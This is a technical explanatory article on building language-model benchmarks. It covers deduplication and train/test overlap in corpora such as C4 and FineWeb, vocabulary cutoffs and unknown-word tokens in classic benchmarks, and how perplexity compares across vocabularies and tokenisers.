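Lee and colleagues applied the suffix array and MinHash to C4, RealNews, the One Billion Word Benchmark and the English part of Wiki-40B, a cleaned collection of Wikipedia articles. Each example is a single sentence in the One Billion Word Benchmark and a whole document in the other three datasets.

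| Dataset | Training examples with a near-duplicate in training | Validation examples with a near-duplicate in training | Training tokens in a repeated 50-token passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 3.04% | 4.60% | 7.18% |
| RealNews | 13.63% | 14.35% | 19.4% |
| One Billion Word Benchmark | 4.86% | 4.92% | 0.76% |
| Wiki-40B | 0.39% | 0.72% | 2.76% |

The builders of C4, RealNews and the One Billion Word Benchmark had already removed some duplicates. An exact comparison would miss most of those that remained, such as syndicated news with a different dateline or computer-generated pages with different product names. In C4, most of the near-duplicate clusters were pairs, but 280 had more than 5,000 members, and the largest had 250,933.

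The One Billion Word Benchmark has by far the lowest share of repeated 50-token passages, mainly because most of its sentences are too short to contain one. They average 32 tokens, and 90% have fewer than 50, so the suffix-array method misses these shorter sentences even when identical copies exist. In the GPT-2 paper, Radford and colleagues counted shared runs of eight words instead and found a 13.2% overlap between the benchmark's test and training sets, which is higher than either deduplication method suggests.

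The published Transformer-XL model, a neural network trained on the One Billion Word Benchmark, had a perplexity of 21.77 on the whole validation set, 10.11 on the sentences with a near-duplicate in the training set, and 23.58 on the unique sentences. The overlap therefore made its overall perplexity about 8% lower than its perplexity on new sentences, a difference of 0.12 bits per word. These three perplexities are consistent only if the duplicated sentences contain about 9% of the words, so those sentences are probably longer than average.

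RealNews has more duplicates, but they had less effect on the models trained on it. The larger version of GROVER, one of those models, had a perplexity of 7.68 on articles with near-duplicates, 9.45 on unique articles and 9.15 overall.

Some of the gap could exist without any copying, because the kind of text that gets reprinted may also be easier to predict. Lee and colleagues' training experiment helps separate the two explanations. They trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on three versions of C4: the original, one without near-duplicates and one without repeated passages. They also trained 110-million-parameter models three times on each version to see how much the scores varied by chance.

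All the smaller models had similar perplexities on the original C4 validation set and on its unique examples. But on validation examples with copies in the original training set, the models trained on deduplicated text did significantly worse than the model trained on the original. The larger models showed the same pattern. Since the models were tested on the same examples, the difference must come from their training, so at least part of the original model's low perplexity on duplicates is due to memorization.

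Deduplication did not make the models worse at predicting other text. On Wiki-40B, removing repeated passages from the training data lowered the larger model's perplexity by almost 3 points, while perplexity varied by about 1 point between repeated runs of the smaller models. Deduplication also greatly reduced copying. When the larger models generated text without a prompt after one pass through the data, 1.9% of the tokens from the model trained on the original C4 belonged to 50-token passages copied from its training data. The share was below 0.2% for the models trained on deduplicated text.

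### Deduplicating before the split

Benchmark builders should remove duplicates before they divide the text into training and held-out sets. If a sentence occurs c times and they hold out a random 1% of the corpus, a held-out copy has at least one duplicate in the training set with probability 1 − 0.01^(c−1), which is 99% for a sentence that occurs twice.

In the news text behind the One Billion Word Benchmark, at least 71% of the words belonged to sentences that occurred more than once. If Chelba and colleagues had split the text before removing duplicates, about 70% of the held-out words would have been in sentences that also appeared in the training set. Deduplicating each set separately afterwards would not have removed this overlap, because neither pass would have compared the two sets.

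Duplicates left in a dataset can end up in both the training and validation sets when it is split. In C4, Lee and colleagues found one 61-word passage from a wedding website 61,036 times in the training set and 61 times in the validation set. It accounts for 0.02% of the examples in each, as expected from a random split. Such overlap raises scores and can lead developers to choose the wrong model, because it favours the model that memorizes most.

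*Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which describes a corpus of Polish texts from before 1918, gives the same reason for deduplicating first and warns that duplicates on both sides of a split turn validation into "a recall test". Its MinHash pass removed only 418 of 298,102 documents. But a later check of 2,944 documents sampled for the held-out side found that 180, about 6%, had at least half their text in the training set. A short extract from a long book has a low Jaccard index with the book because most of the book's n-grams are missing from the extract. Measuring the share of the test document that occurs in the training set detects this kind of overlap much more reliably.

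If a duplicate falls in both the training and held-out sets, the builders have to decide which copy to delete. Lee and colleagues keep the one in the validation or test set and delete the one in training. This leaves the test text unchanged, so researchers can still compare new results with older ones, and the deletion hardly affects the much larger training set. The builders of the Polish corpus instead returned the 180 documents to the training set. That preserves training text but makes the test set less typical, because it removes the works that other publications reprinted or quoted at length.

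Neither remedy helps once a model has trained on the overlapping text, but researchers can still report its scores on duplicated and unique examples separately, as Lee and colleagues did for Transformer-XL.

When duplicates are all on the same side of the split, it matters less which copy is kept, and corpus builders follow different rules. *Wieszcz-XIX* keeps the longest version, and FineWeb keeps a random one. *K2-V2* (2025) keeps documents from curated sources over pages from general web crawls, and newer documents over older ones.

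### Within each crawl or across all of them

Most open training corpora now start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web snapshots collected since 2007. A page that stays online can appear in dozens of these snapshots. If builders remove duplicates only within each snapshot, a copy of the page remains in every snapshot that included it. They can remove these extra copies by deduplicating across the whole collection.

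Penedo and colleagues trained clearly better models when they deduplicated each of 96 snapshots separately than when they deduplicated the whole collection together, although they had expected the opposite. To deduplicate the whole collection, they started with the newest snapshot and worked backwards, deleting from each snapshot anything that matched a newer one. This removed up to 90% of the text in the oldest snapshots and left 4 trillion tokens. Models trained on a sample of the result scored little better on question-answering and reasoning tests than models trained with no deduplication. Deduplicating each snapshot separately kept 20 trillion tokens.

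To find out why, the team looked at a snapshot from 2013. They trained one model on the 31 billion tokens that had survived deduplication and another on 171 billion tokens from the deleted text, after removing duplicates within it. The model trained on the deleted text did better. The surviving text contained more advertisements, lists of keywords and badly formatted pages, probably because good pages tend to stay online and reappear in later snapshots, so deleting everything that reappears leaves mostly poor pages in the old snapshots.

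Penedo and colleagues also tried lighter methods across the 20 trillion tokens, such as keeping one document per web address or one copy of each line, but all of them produced worse models. The team suggests that most of the benefit comes from deleting clusters with hundreds of thousands of copies, and that deleting clusters with fewer than about 100 can do harm.

These experiments may underestimate the harm of keeping duplicates, though. The models were trained on 350 billion tokens sampled from 20 trillion, so a page with 100 copies in the full corpus would appear in the sample about twice on average. Training on the full corpus would include all 100 copies.

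Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) also found no benefit from removing near-duplicate documents across a whole corpus. In a study at Tencent, *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining*, they applied MinHash to all of FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational text from FineWeb. The corpus shrank from 6.28 trillion tokens to 1.01 trillion, and the average score of models trained on equal amounts of text fell slightly, from 51.89 to 51.51.

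The team then removed repeated lines and sentences from the remaining documents. Keeping one copy of each raised the average to 52.14. A graded rule, which kept more copies of shorter or less repeated passages, raised it to 52.90. The rule keeps 8 copies of a very short passage that occurs 10 times, but only one copy of a passage of 512 characters or more. The team reasoned that passages with many copies are mostly menus, notices and advertisements, whereas those with only a few include quotations and ordinary paragraphs. All these differences are about a point or less, and the established suffix-array method reached 52.79, so the evidence for this exact rule is weak.

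The Tencent paper also explains how computing limits affect deduplication. Suffix arrays for a large corpus take so much memory that builders usually divide the text into parts, called shards, and process each one separately, so the program never compares copies in different shards. If the program deletes every copy that shares a shard with another, and the builders scatter a passage's C copies at random over N shards, the expected share of copies that survives is (1 − 1/N)^(C−1). With 100 shards, a passage that occurs twice keeps 99% of its copies on average, and one that occurs 500 times keeps under 1%. Two teams with the same matching rule but different numbers of shards would therefore end up with different corpora.

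Several recent corpora remove duplicates widely but record how many there were. *FineWeb2* (2025) deduplicates across all crawls within each language and saves the size of every cluster. Deduplication generally improved the models, but the gains varied greatly between languages. Repeating some documents during training according to their cluster size, which the paper calls rehydration, helped even in languages where deduplication alone had helped little. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026) does much the same for European Portuguese, but caps the weight of very large clusters because they are usually spam or boilerplate. *K2-V2* uses a Bloom filter to reduce the workload, removes near-duplicates across 99 snapshots and its curated sources, and then deliberately repeats selected text.

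*CuraWeb* (2026) reduces 23.29 billion documents to 7.97 billion with MinHash and then to 6.42 billion with semantic deduplication, which looks for similar meaning as well as similar wording.

All this evidence concerns which text makes the best training data, but a test set has different requirements. If builders deduplicate each snapshot separately and then hold out random documents, many of those documents will have copies from other snapshots in the training set. Builders need to compare held-out text with the entire training set, even if they keep repeated pages for training. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* similarly distinguishes by purpose, counting 118 million articles for research on what language models train on and 58 million for article search.

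### Thresholds and repeated language

No natural boundary separates near-duplicates from texts that are merely similar. Lee and colleagues show pairs of C4 pages with an edit similarity of almost exactly 0.8, the cutoff below which their method would have kept both pages. In one pair, two parking advertisements differ mainly in the name of the restaurant. In another, two hospital pages differ in the hospital, the place and the procedure. In Wiki-40B, their method matched the articles on two categories of a Pakistani television award because both begin with the same explanation of how to read the list of winners.

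Stated similarity thresholds can be misleading. FineWeb and the Armenian corpus in *From Zero to Hero* both compare 5-grams using 14 buckets of 8 hashes, but the target similarity is given as 0.75 for FineWeb and 0.72 for the Armenian corpus. *SlimPajama-DC* (2023) uses a threshold of 0.8 on 13-grams, which is stricter than 0.8 on 5-grams because one changed word can affect 13 of them instead of 5.

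Two deduplication programs with similar settings can also disagree. The Armenian team ran a second tool on its corpus with the same number of buckets and hashes, but with runs of 30 characters instead of 5 words. The clusters that both tools found had a median similarity of 0.79. Those that only one tool found had a median of 0.62, a level at which a match depends largely on chance. A benchmark's builders need to publish the deduplicated files because a description of the method is not enough to reproduce them exactly.

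The other drawback is that deduplication removes repetition that is a normal part of the language. People reuse greetings, legal notices, weather reports and standard phrases, and a phone keyboard should predict a common reply more readily than a rare one. In a corpus that keeps one copy of each sentence, a reply sent by thousands of people counts no more than one sent by a single person. The effect is strongest for short sentences, which different writers often produce independently.

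Lee and colleagues did not test whether deduplication has harmful effects, but they suggest two that it might have. It could make a model worse at answering factual questions from memory, because repetition helps the model memorize. It could also remove credits and source notes, which recur across many documents, while leaving the text they belong to.

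## Vocabulary cutoffs and unknown words

After removing duplicate sentences, Chelba and colleagues built the vocabulary of the One Billion Word Benchmark from every word that occurred at least three times in the remaining text. It has 793,471 entries, including the sentence markers. The unknown token, UNK, replaces any other word. When a rare surname missing from the vocabulary comes up in the test text, a model only has to predict UNK, which is much easier than predicting the name.

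A vocabulary cutoff lowers perplexity. By how much depends mainly on the share of words in the text that fall outside the vocabulary, which ranges from about one in 20 to one in 350 in the best-known benchmarks.

### The long tail of rare words

In any large text, a few words such as "the" and "of" occur constantly, while most distinct words occur only a handful of times. According to Zipf's law, a word's count is roughly inversely proportional to its rank, so the 2,000th most common word occurs about half as often as the 1,000th. It follows that the number of distinct words with a count of at least k is roughly proportional to 1/k. In a corpus with C distinct words:

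- about C/3 occur at least three times
- about C − C/2 = C/2 occur exactly once
- about C/2 − C/3 = C/6 occur exactly twice

The One Billion Word Benchmark fits this pattern well. If the 793,471 words in its vocabulary are a third of the total, the text had about 2.4 million distinct words. The two-thirds discarded by the cutoff would account for about 2 million of the roughly 800 million words of running text, or 0.25%. This is close to the 0.28% of test-set words that Chelba and colleagues report as unknown.

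Rare words keep appearing as a corpus grows, because new text brings new names, figures and misspellings. Merity and colleagues applied the same cutoff to both editions of WikiText. The larger edition, WikiText-103, has 49 times as much training text as WikiText-2 and a vocabulary eight times as large.

### Why models needed a fixed list

A model that predicts whole words can give probability only to words in its vocabulary, so a single test word outside it would leave the perplexity undefined. Benchmark builders avoid this by replacing rare words in the training text, and out-of-vocabulary words in the test text, with the token UNK. The model learns from the training text how often UNK occurs and in which contexts, so it can give UNK a probability wherever it replaces a word in the test text.

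Developers of speech recognisers had a further reason to keep the list short. A recogniser can only output words from its dictionary, and each extra word gives it more possibilities to search. According to the online notes for a *Speech Recognition Course*, a longer list leaves fewer words that the recogniser can't produce, but adding very rare words hardly improves accuracy and can reduce it, because there are more similar-sounding words to confuse.

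In neural networks, a large vocabulary takes more memory and computation because the output layer holds a separate set of weights for every word. The best single model that Jozefowicz and colleagues trained on the One Billion Word Benchmark had 1.04 billion weights, about 820 million of them in this layer. To speed up training, they compared each correct word with a sample of 8,192 others instead of the whole vocabulary, which reduced the computation about a hundredfold. Testing still requires the whole vocabulary, because a true probability depends on a sum over every word. Merity and colleagues ran out of memory when they tried to train a large network on WikiText-2, probably because its vocabulary is more than three times that of the Penn Treebank.

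Rare words can also use up a model's capacity. When Jozefowicz and colleagues cut the vocabulary to the 100,000 most frequent words, the gap between training and test scores narrowed. They took this as a sign that the full-vocabulary model devoted too much capacity to rare words.

### Cutting by size or by count

Benchmark builders can fix the vocabulary size and keep the N most frequent words, or they can set a minimum count and keep every word that reaches it. A fixed size makes the amount of computation predictable. A minimum count lets the vocabulary grow with the corpus and ensures that a model has at least a few examples of every word it must predict.

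Speech researchers mostly fixed the size of the vocabulary. Paul and Baker (1992), in *The Design for the Wall Street Journal-based CSR Corpus*, set up recognition tests with vocabularies of 5,000 and 20,000 words, based on word frequencies in the newspaper. The closed versions contained only words on the list, while the open versions also contained unlisted words, as ordinary dictation would. The 20,000-word test remained in use for decades. Hwang and Sung (2016), in *Character-Level Language Modeling with Hierarchical Recurrent Neural Networks*, ran their speech recogniser on the evaluation set from November 1992.

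*A Neural Probabilistic Language Model* (Bengio et al., 2003) used two kinds of vocabulary cutoff. For the Brown corpus, about a million words of American English, it merged all words that occurred three times or fewer into one symbol, which reduced the vocabulary from 47,578 words to 16,383. For a larger collection of Associated Press news, it kept only the most frequent words, which reduced the vocabulary from 148,721 to 17,964. It also replaced proper nouns with a separate symbol, so a model had to predict only that a name came next, not which name.

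The Penn Treebank vocabulary contains the 10,000 most frequent words. UNK replaces 4.8% of the words in the text, even though lower-casing and replacing numbers had already merged many rare forms. In Merity and colleagues' plot of word counts against rank, the Penn Treebank curve stops at 10,000 words, whereas about two-thirds of the WikiText-2 vocabulary lies beyond that rank.

Chelba and colleagues instead required a count of at least 3, and Merity and colleagues copied this rule for WikiText. The right minimum depends on the purpose and the size of the corpus. When Google released n-gram counts from a trillion words of web text in 2006, it replaced every word that occurred fewer than 200 times. This cutoff kept the files manageable but would have removed nearly the whole vocabulary of a corpus as small as the Penn Treebank.

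### How UNK lowers perplexity

Google's *README.perplexity_and_such* (2013), a note distributed with the One Billion Word Benchmark, uses the sentence "I like bench-marking" to explain how unknown words are scored. The last word is not in the vocabulary, so the model must predict "I", "like", UNK and the end marker. All four predictions count towards the perplexity, and the unknown-word rate is one in four. Shazeer, Pelemans and Chelba (2014), in *Skip-gram Language Modeling Using Sparse Non-negative Matrix Probability Estimation*, describe this as common practice and add that researchers usually report the unknown-word rate alongside the perplexity.

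The unknown-word rate matters because UNK combines the probabilities of many words. Suppose a model gives UNK a probability of 1/8, which costs 3 bits, at a point where the newspaper printed an unusual surname. Predicting the surname itself might cost 20 bits, since the model would have to pick it out from hundreds of thousands of possible words. UNK therefore saves the model 17 bits. If 2.6% of the words in the text are unknown, the average saving is

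0.026 × (20 − 3) = 0.44 bits per word

A model with a reported perplexity of 60 would have a perplexity of 60 × 2^0.44, or about 82, if it had to predict the actual words. The table applies the same two penalties to four benchmarks. The 0.28% rate for the One Billion Word Benchmark comes from its test set and amounts to about 447 of 159,658 words. Merity and colleagues give the other three rates for each whole corpus.

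| Benchmark | Words kept | Vocabulary | Unknown words | Perplexity of 60 if the model predicted the actual words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank | 10,000 most frequent | 10,000 | 4.8% | 106 |
| WikiText-2 | count of 3 or more | 33,278 | 2.6% | 82 |
| WikiText-103 | count of 3 or more | 267,735 | 0.4% | 63 |
| One Billion Word Benchmark | count of 3 or more | 793,471 | 0.28% | 62 |

The losses are invented, and a real model's losses would differ between benchmarks. UNK is harder to predict where it is rare. A model that used no context and predicted UNK at its overall frequency would have a loss of 4.4 bits per UNK on the Penn Treebank, 5.3 on WikiText-2 and 8.5 on the One Billion Word Benchmark. Context reduces these losses, because an unlisted word is far more likely after "Mr." than after "of the". But the order of the benchmarks would be the same under any plausible losses. Replacing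 words with UNK hides much of the original text's difficulty on the Penn Treebank and very little on the One Billion Word Benchmark.

A short enough vocabulary makes the score meaningless. If the builders replaced every word with UNK, a model could predict UNK with probability 1 and reach a perplexity of 1 without learning anything about English. If it also had to predict the ends of sentences, the perplexity would be slightly higher. The Penn Treebank test set has 3,761 sentences and 78,669 words, so a model that used only the proportion of end markers would have a perplexity of about 1.2.

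### The same articles with two vocabularies

WikiText comes close to a controlled comparison of vocabularies. WikiText-2 and WikiText-103 use the same 60 test articles, with 245,569 tokens after the same cleaning, so their test sets differ only in vocabulary. At the rates Merity and colleagues report, about 6,400 of those tokens would be UNK in WikiText-2 and about 1,000 in WikiText-103. A model tested on WikiText-103 therefore has to predict about 5,400 words that a model tested on WikiText-2 can treat as unknown.

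Suppose a model's loss averages 15 bits on each of these words and 3 bits when UNK replaces them. They make up 2.2% of the text, so the longer list adds 0.26 bits per word. A perplexity of 60 on the WikiText-2 version would become 72 on the WikiText-103 version of the same articles, even if the model predicted all the other words equally well.

Published results for WikiText-2 and WikiText-103 can't be used to measure the effect of vocabulary size, because WikiText-103 also has far more training text. The extra text makes the model better at predicting most words, while the larger vocabulary makes the test harder. To isolate the effect of vocabulary, an experiment would have to train on the same articles twice and change only the vocabulary.

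### Rare words separate good models from weak ones

A cutoff can also shrink the difference between two models. Merity and colleagues grouped the words of the Penn Treebank by frequency and found that their copying network's advantage over an ordinary network grew as the words became rarer. In a similar comparison by Jozefowicz and colleagues, using 25 groups of words from the One Billion Word Benchmark, their best network beat the Kneser-Ney 5-gram model in every group, and by a wide margin on the rare words.

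The name Rosenthal occurs only three times in the Penn Treebank training text. The copying network predicted it in one article by going back 65 words to an earlier mention of Bruce Rosenthal. With a slightly shorter vocabulary list, both mentions would have been UNK, and the network would have received no credit for identifying the right person. Because every unlisted word becomes UNK, a model also can't learn from the text that an unlisted name has come up again.

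### Did the test words help to set the list?

Strictly, builders should choose the vocabulary from the training text alone. If they count words in the whole corpus, the test set influences which words enter the vocabulary. For example, if the cutoff is 3 occurrences, a word that occurs twice in the training text and once in the test set is included only because of the test set.

The word counts behind the One Billion Word vocabulary probably included the test data. Chelba and colleagues describe building the vocabulary from the full deduplicated text before shuffling the sentences and setting some aside. This can't be confirmed from the released scripts, because Google's list of the files they produce doesn't include a vocabulary.

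The unknown-word rate also does not show whether the builders counted words in the whole corpus or only in the training text. Under the 1/k pattern, a vocabulary of this size would leave about 0.25% of the test words unknown in the first case and about 0.33% in the second. The reported rate of 0.28% is between the two.

The effect on this benchmark is tiny, because the two methods would differ on about 125 of the 159,658 test words. Even if each of these words added 10 bits more to a model's total loss than UNK would, the average loss would rise by less than 0.01 bits per word, raising a perplexity of 67.6 to about 68.0. The choice matters more for a small corpus such as WikiText-2, whose test set is more than a tenth the size of its training set. Merity and colleagues do not specify which portions they counted.

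### What the distributed files contain

Chelba and colleagues list replacing rare words with UNK as part of preparing the data, but the files that researchers download appear to contain the original words. Google lists no separate version of the text with UNK in it, and two programs written to read the files also suggest that the rare words were not replaced.

TensorFlow's *data utils* (2016) loads the vocabulary and the sentences separately, then replaces any word that isn't in the vocabulary with UNK. For models that read spelling, it also passes on the unlisted word's characters, which would be pointless if the sentence file had only a placeholder. The loader in GluonNLP, an open-source language-processing library, also downloads the vocabulary as a separate file. Jozefowicz and colleagues describe the data set's unlisted words as marked with UNK, but they may be referring to the result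 of such a loading step.

Each research team therefore has to replace the rare words itself. A team that downloaded the benchmark and built its own list from the first 10 million words would have a much shorter vocabulary, more unknown words and a lower perplexity, even if its model predicted no better. But keeping the original words lets models that build words from characters or fragments predict the real text, which the Penn Treebank files don't allow.

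### Leaving unknown words out of the score

A simple remedy is to score a model only on the words it knows. SRILM, a widely used toolkit for n-gram models from the research institute SRI International, does this under some settings. Its author, Stolcke (2007), in *Perplexity in "ngram"*, explained to a user that the program excludes words with zero probability from the perplexity and reports their number separately. These include all unlisted words if the model has no unknown token. *OOV calculations*, another exchange on the toolkit's mailing list, gives the formula:

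perplexity = 10^(−L / (words − unknown words + sentences))

L is the base-10 logarithm of the probability of all the words the program scored. The formula includes the number of sentences because each sentence has an end marker to predict. The program treats listed words with zero probability the same way as unknown words.

A user's output in *Calculate perplexity* (2014) illustrates the formula. The text had 66,817 words in 18,657 sentences, and 5,285 of the words were unknown. Counting one end-of-sentence prediction per sentence and excluding the unknown words gives 80,189 predictions. Their total base-10 log-probability is −259,950, for a perplexity of 1,745. The calculation ignores 8% of the words, presumably the hardest to predict. If the model had given each of them a probability of 2⁻²⁰, or 20 bits per word, the perplexity would have been about 2,590.

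Skipping unknown words can raise or lower the perplexity. In the example with a perplexity of 60, the loss on UNK is only 3 bits, compared with an average of 5.9 bits per word, so leaving UNK out raises the perplexity to about 63. In a corpus where UNK is rare and its loss is 8 bits, leaving it out would lower the perplexity slightly.

The more serious problem is that models with different lists are tested on different words. The program skips any word that isn't on a model's list, so a shorter list makes the test easier. A model whose list contained only "the" and the end marker could give each a probability of 1/2 everywhere and have a perplexity of 2, because the program would never test it on any other word. When the same user asked whether a model with more unknown words and a lower perplexity was better, Stolcke replied "Possibly" and advised against comparing models with different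 vocabularies.

SRILM's output also may not show which convention a researcher used. In *compute perplexity*, a user reports a run on 21,450 words with no unknown words, although a separate count had found 393 (1.83%). A respondent asks whether the user had trained the model with a probability for unknown words. If so, SRILM treats UNK as an ordinary word, includes it in the perplexity and reports zero unknown words.

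The usual Penn Treebank scores count UNK in this way. Pelemans (2014), in *reproduce Penn Treebank KN5 results*, set SRILM to score UNK and obtained a perplexity of 141.46 for a 5-gram model, very close to the published 141.2. SRILM again counted zero unknown words, even though UNK makes up nearly 5% of the corpus. Pelemans questioned the value of experiments that include UNK in the perplexity, but leaving it out would have made the result incomparable with all earlier results.

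### Adjusted perplexity

Joerg Ueberla proposed a correction in 1994 that keeps unknown words in the score and charges the model for not identifying them. If the test text contains m different unknown words, the calculation divides the probability of UNK equally among them. Each occurrence then costs an extra log₂ m bits:

log₂(adjusted perplexity) = log₂(perplexity) + (u / N) × log₂ m

In this formula, u is the number of times unknown words occur and N is the total number of predictions. Suppose 2.6% of the words in the test set are unknown, and these are occurrences of 4,000 different words. Each occurrence adds 12 bits to the total, which raises the average by 0.31 bits per word and the perplexity from 60 to about 74.

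The correction removes most of the advantage of a small vocabulary. A model that replaced every word with UNK would have a perplexity of 1 before the correction, but afterwards its perplexity would equal the number of different words in the test text.

However, m depends on the test text as well as the model. A longer test set contains more distinct unknown words, so the same model gets a worse adjusted score on it. Doubling m adds one bit per unknown word, which raises perplexity by nearly 2% at an unknown-word rate of 2.6%. The correction also relies on the full set of unknown words, which no real model has because it is available only after someone has read the test text. Identifying a word that could be any string of letters usually takes more bits than the correction adds.

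Other versions of the correction fix the number of possible words in advance. ManKier's *ngramperplexity*, a manual page for a different n-gram program, lists settings for the probability of unknown words and for the size of the class they belong to, which is 10,000 by default. Choosing among 10,000 equally likely words takes 13.3 bits. Setting the size to 100,000 would add 3.3 bits per unknown word, which would raise the perplexity by about 6% if 2.6% of words were unknown. Two teams' scores would be comparable only if they used the same setting.

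An equal division also ignores differences between the unknown words. *Adding n-grams to an existing LM*, from the SRILM mailing list, describes a more general method. Each time an unlisted word X occurs, the researcher adds the logarithm of p(X | UNK), the share of UNK's probability that belongs to X. This treats UNK as a class of words and X as one of its members. A plausible surname could then have a larger share than a random string, but the researcher needs a way to set the shares for words the model has never encountered.

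### Spelling the unknown words

A second model that predicts characters can supply these shares. Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues (1992) used one in *An Estimate of an Upper Bound for the Entropy of English*. Their main model predicted each word from the two before it, using a list of about 293,000 entries. When it came to an unlisted word, it predicted UNK, and the character model then spelled the word out. The word's full probability is

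p(word) = p(UNK | context) × p(c₁) × p(c₂ | c₁) × … × p(end | all the characters)

where c₁, c₂ and so on are the word's characters. If UNK costs 3 bits and the model then spells the surname Kowalczyk, it has to predict nine letters and the end of the word. At an average of 1.7 bits each, the spelling costs 17 bits and the whole word costs 20.

With this method, Brown and colleagues could account for every character of the test text, and they reported an average of 1.75 bits per character. A larger vocabulary changes which words the model predicts whole and which it spells, but it no longer makes the test harder or easier.

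The next table compares the four ways of scoring the same hypothetical model. In each case, 2.6% of the words are unknown, the model's loss on each UNK is 3 bits, and the predictions for all other words are the same.

| Treatment of unknown words | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Count UNK as an ordinary word | 60 |
| Leave unknown words out | 63 |
| Adjusted perplexity with 4,000 different unknown words | 74 |
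| Spell each unknown word at a total cost of 20 bits | 82 |

A character model that spells out unlisted words wastes some probability on strings that never occur, such as misspellings. It may also give some to words that are already on the list, which the main model would predict whole. Any probability wasted on those listed words makes the calculated loss on unlisted words slightly too high.

Jozefowicz and colleagues measured how much probability one character-based model assigned to strings outside the vocabulary. They took a trained word-level network and replaced its output layer with a smaller network that predicts the next word one character at a time. The resulting model reached a perplexity of 49.0 on the One Billion Word Benchmark. They then excluded every string outside the vocabulary and rescaled the remaining probabilities, which they say takes a great deal of computation. The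 perplexity fell to 47.9, which implies that the model had assigned about 2% of its probability to the excluded strings.

That adjustment accounts for very little of the gap between this model and the best word-level model, which had a perplexity of 30.0. Even at 47.9, the character-based model needed 0.68 bits more per word. Jozefowicz and colleagues froze the original network before attaching the new output layer, so these results do not show how well the two parts would have worked if trained together.

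The same paper used spelling in two other ways. In the model that reached 30.0, a small network reads the characters of each preceding word, so the model can make use of a word it has never encountered. For instance, it places the misspelling "incerdible" close to "incredible". But the model still chooses its next word from the fixed list, so it can't predict an unlisted word.

Another version also used spelling to compute the output weights for each word. This reduced the model from 1.04 billion weights to 293 million, but raised the perplexity to 39.8. The network had trouble separating words with similar spellings but different meanings. Adding a small learned correction for each listed word lowered the perplexity to 35.8. Jozefowicz and colleagues point out that this design can easily score unlisted words. But to turn a score into a probability, the model has to divide it by a sum over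 all the candidate words, so it still needs a list.

Hwang and Sung did without a word list entirely. Their network predicts text one byte at a time, with one part that follows the characters and a slower part that updates at the end of each word. They converted its score into a perplexity per word:

perplexity = 2^(bits per character × characters / words)

The larger of Hwang and Sung's two networks scored 1.140 bits per character on the One Billion Word Benchmark, which corresponds to a perplexity of 60.7. The Kneser-Ney 5-gram model had a perplexity of 67.6 with about 50 times as many parameters. If Hwang and Sung tested on the distributed files, their network also had to spell the 0.28% of words that the 5-gram model could predict as UNK. At 17 extra bits per unknown word, that would have added about 0.05 bits per word to the network's score, so its measured lead of 0.16 bits per word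 probably understates its advantage.

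## Comparing models that use different tokenisers

Hwang and Sung's network predicted bytes, so they had to convert its score before comparing it with a model that predicted words. Comparisons between current language models usually need a similar conversion. Most of these models predict word fragments, which can spell out any text, so they need no unknown token. But each developer's tokeniser divides the same text into a different number of fragments, and perplexity per token is an average over units that another model may not use.

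### Fragments in place of unknown words

Most tokenisers use byte-pair encoding, which *Broken Tokens?* (2025) explains. A program splits a sample of text into bytes, which form the initial vocabulary. It merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens into a new token, adds that token to the vocabulary, and repeats this until the vocabulary reaches the size the developers want. To tokenise a new text, it splits the text into bytes and applies the same merges in the same order.

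A common word usually becomes one token, while a rare surname is split into several fragments or, at worst, single bytes. The model has to predict every piece, so a developer can't lower the perplexity by shortening a word list, which makes adjusted perplexity unnecessary.

The number of tokens in a given amount of text depends heavily on the kind of text. Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021), in *The Pile*, used GPT-2's tokeniser to count the tokens in their collection of 22 datasets. The average token covered 3.4 bytes overall, but 5.0 in abstracts of medical research grants and only 1.2 in a set of mathematics problems.

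### Converting between units

All the common measures start from the total cost of the text. If the model divides a text into T tokens, the cost in nats is

C = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_T)

For a text of W words and B bytes, the three measures are

token perplexity = e^(C / T)

word perplexity = e^(C / W)

bits per byte = C / (B × ln 2)

Only the first depends on the number of tokens. In an invented example, two models predict the same text of 1,000 words and 5,600 bytes.

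| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 1,300 | 1,600 |
| Average loss per token, in nats | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| Total cost, in nats | 3,250 | 3,360 |
| Token perplexity | 12.2 | 8.2 |
| Word perplexity | 25.8 | 28.8 |
| Bits per byte | 0.837 | 0.866 |

Model B has a much lower token perplexity than model A but predicts the text less well. Its tokens are shorter, so each one is easier to predict, but it has to predict 300 more of them. To match model A, it would need an average loss of 2.03 nats per token, or a token perplexity of 7.6.

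The Pile's results show that token perplexity and bits per byte can rank two texts in opposite orders, even for the same model. The smallest GPT-2 model has a token perplexity of 9.9 on the mathematics problems and 26.9 on web pages, so the mathematics looks easier. With the token counts that Gao and colleagues give for each dataset, these figures convert to about 2.69 bits per byte for the mathematics and 1.09 for the web pages. The mathematics has more bits per byte because it has about 3.6 times as many tokens per byte, which outweighs its lower loss per token.

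Word perplexity also removes the effect of the tokeniser, but only if everyone counts words the same way. If a cleaning recipe splits the text into more words, the same total loss gives a lower perplexity, as in the earlier sentence about Mr. Baker's shares.

Bytes are easier to count consistently than characters. Gao and colleagues preferred them because Unicode leaves room for disagreement about what a character is. For example, a file can store "é" as one character or as an "e" followed by a separate accent.

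Cleaning can still change the byte count. In UTF-8, the usual encoding for text, a curly apostrophe takes three bytes and a straight one takes one. If a model predicts either apostrophe equally well, straightening them leaves the total loss unchanged but slightly raises the bits per byte. Evaluators therefore need to divide each model's total loss by the byte length of the same original file.

### Bits per byte in later evaluations

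The Pile (Gao et al.) uses bits per byte as its preferred measure. Paloma (Magnusson et al.) also uses it to compare models with different vocabularies, but treats it as only a partial remedy and prefers that all models use the same tokeniser.

In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared 31 public models from many developers using bits per character, a closely related measure. They tested the models on recent web pages, code and mathematics papers, and compared the results with average scores on tests of knowledge, coding and mathematical reasoning. The correlation was around −0.95 in each area, so models that needed fewer bits generally did better on the tests. This supports comparing models across tokenisers, but a correlation over many models can't show which of two models with similar results is better.

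Evaluations in 2025 and 2026 used different units. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (Vieira, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports bits per string, where a string is one line of the test file. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 248.2 bits per string on WikiText. The strings average about 295 characters, so this is about 0.84 bits per character.

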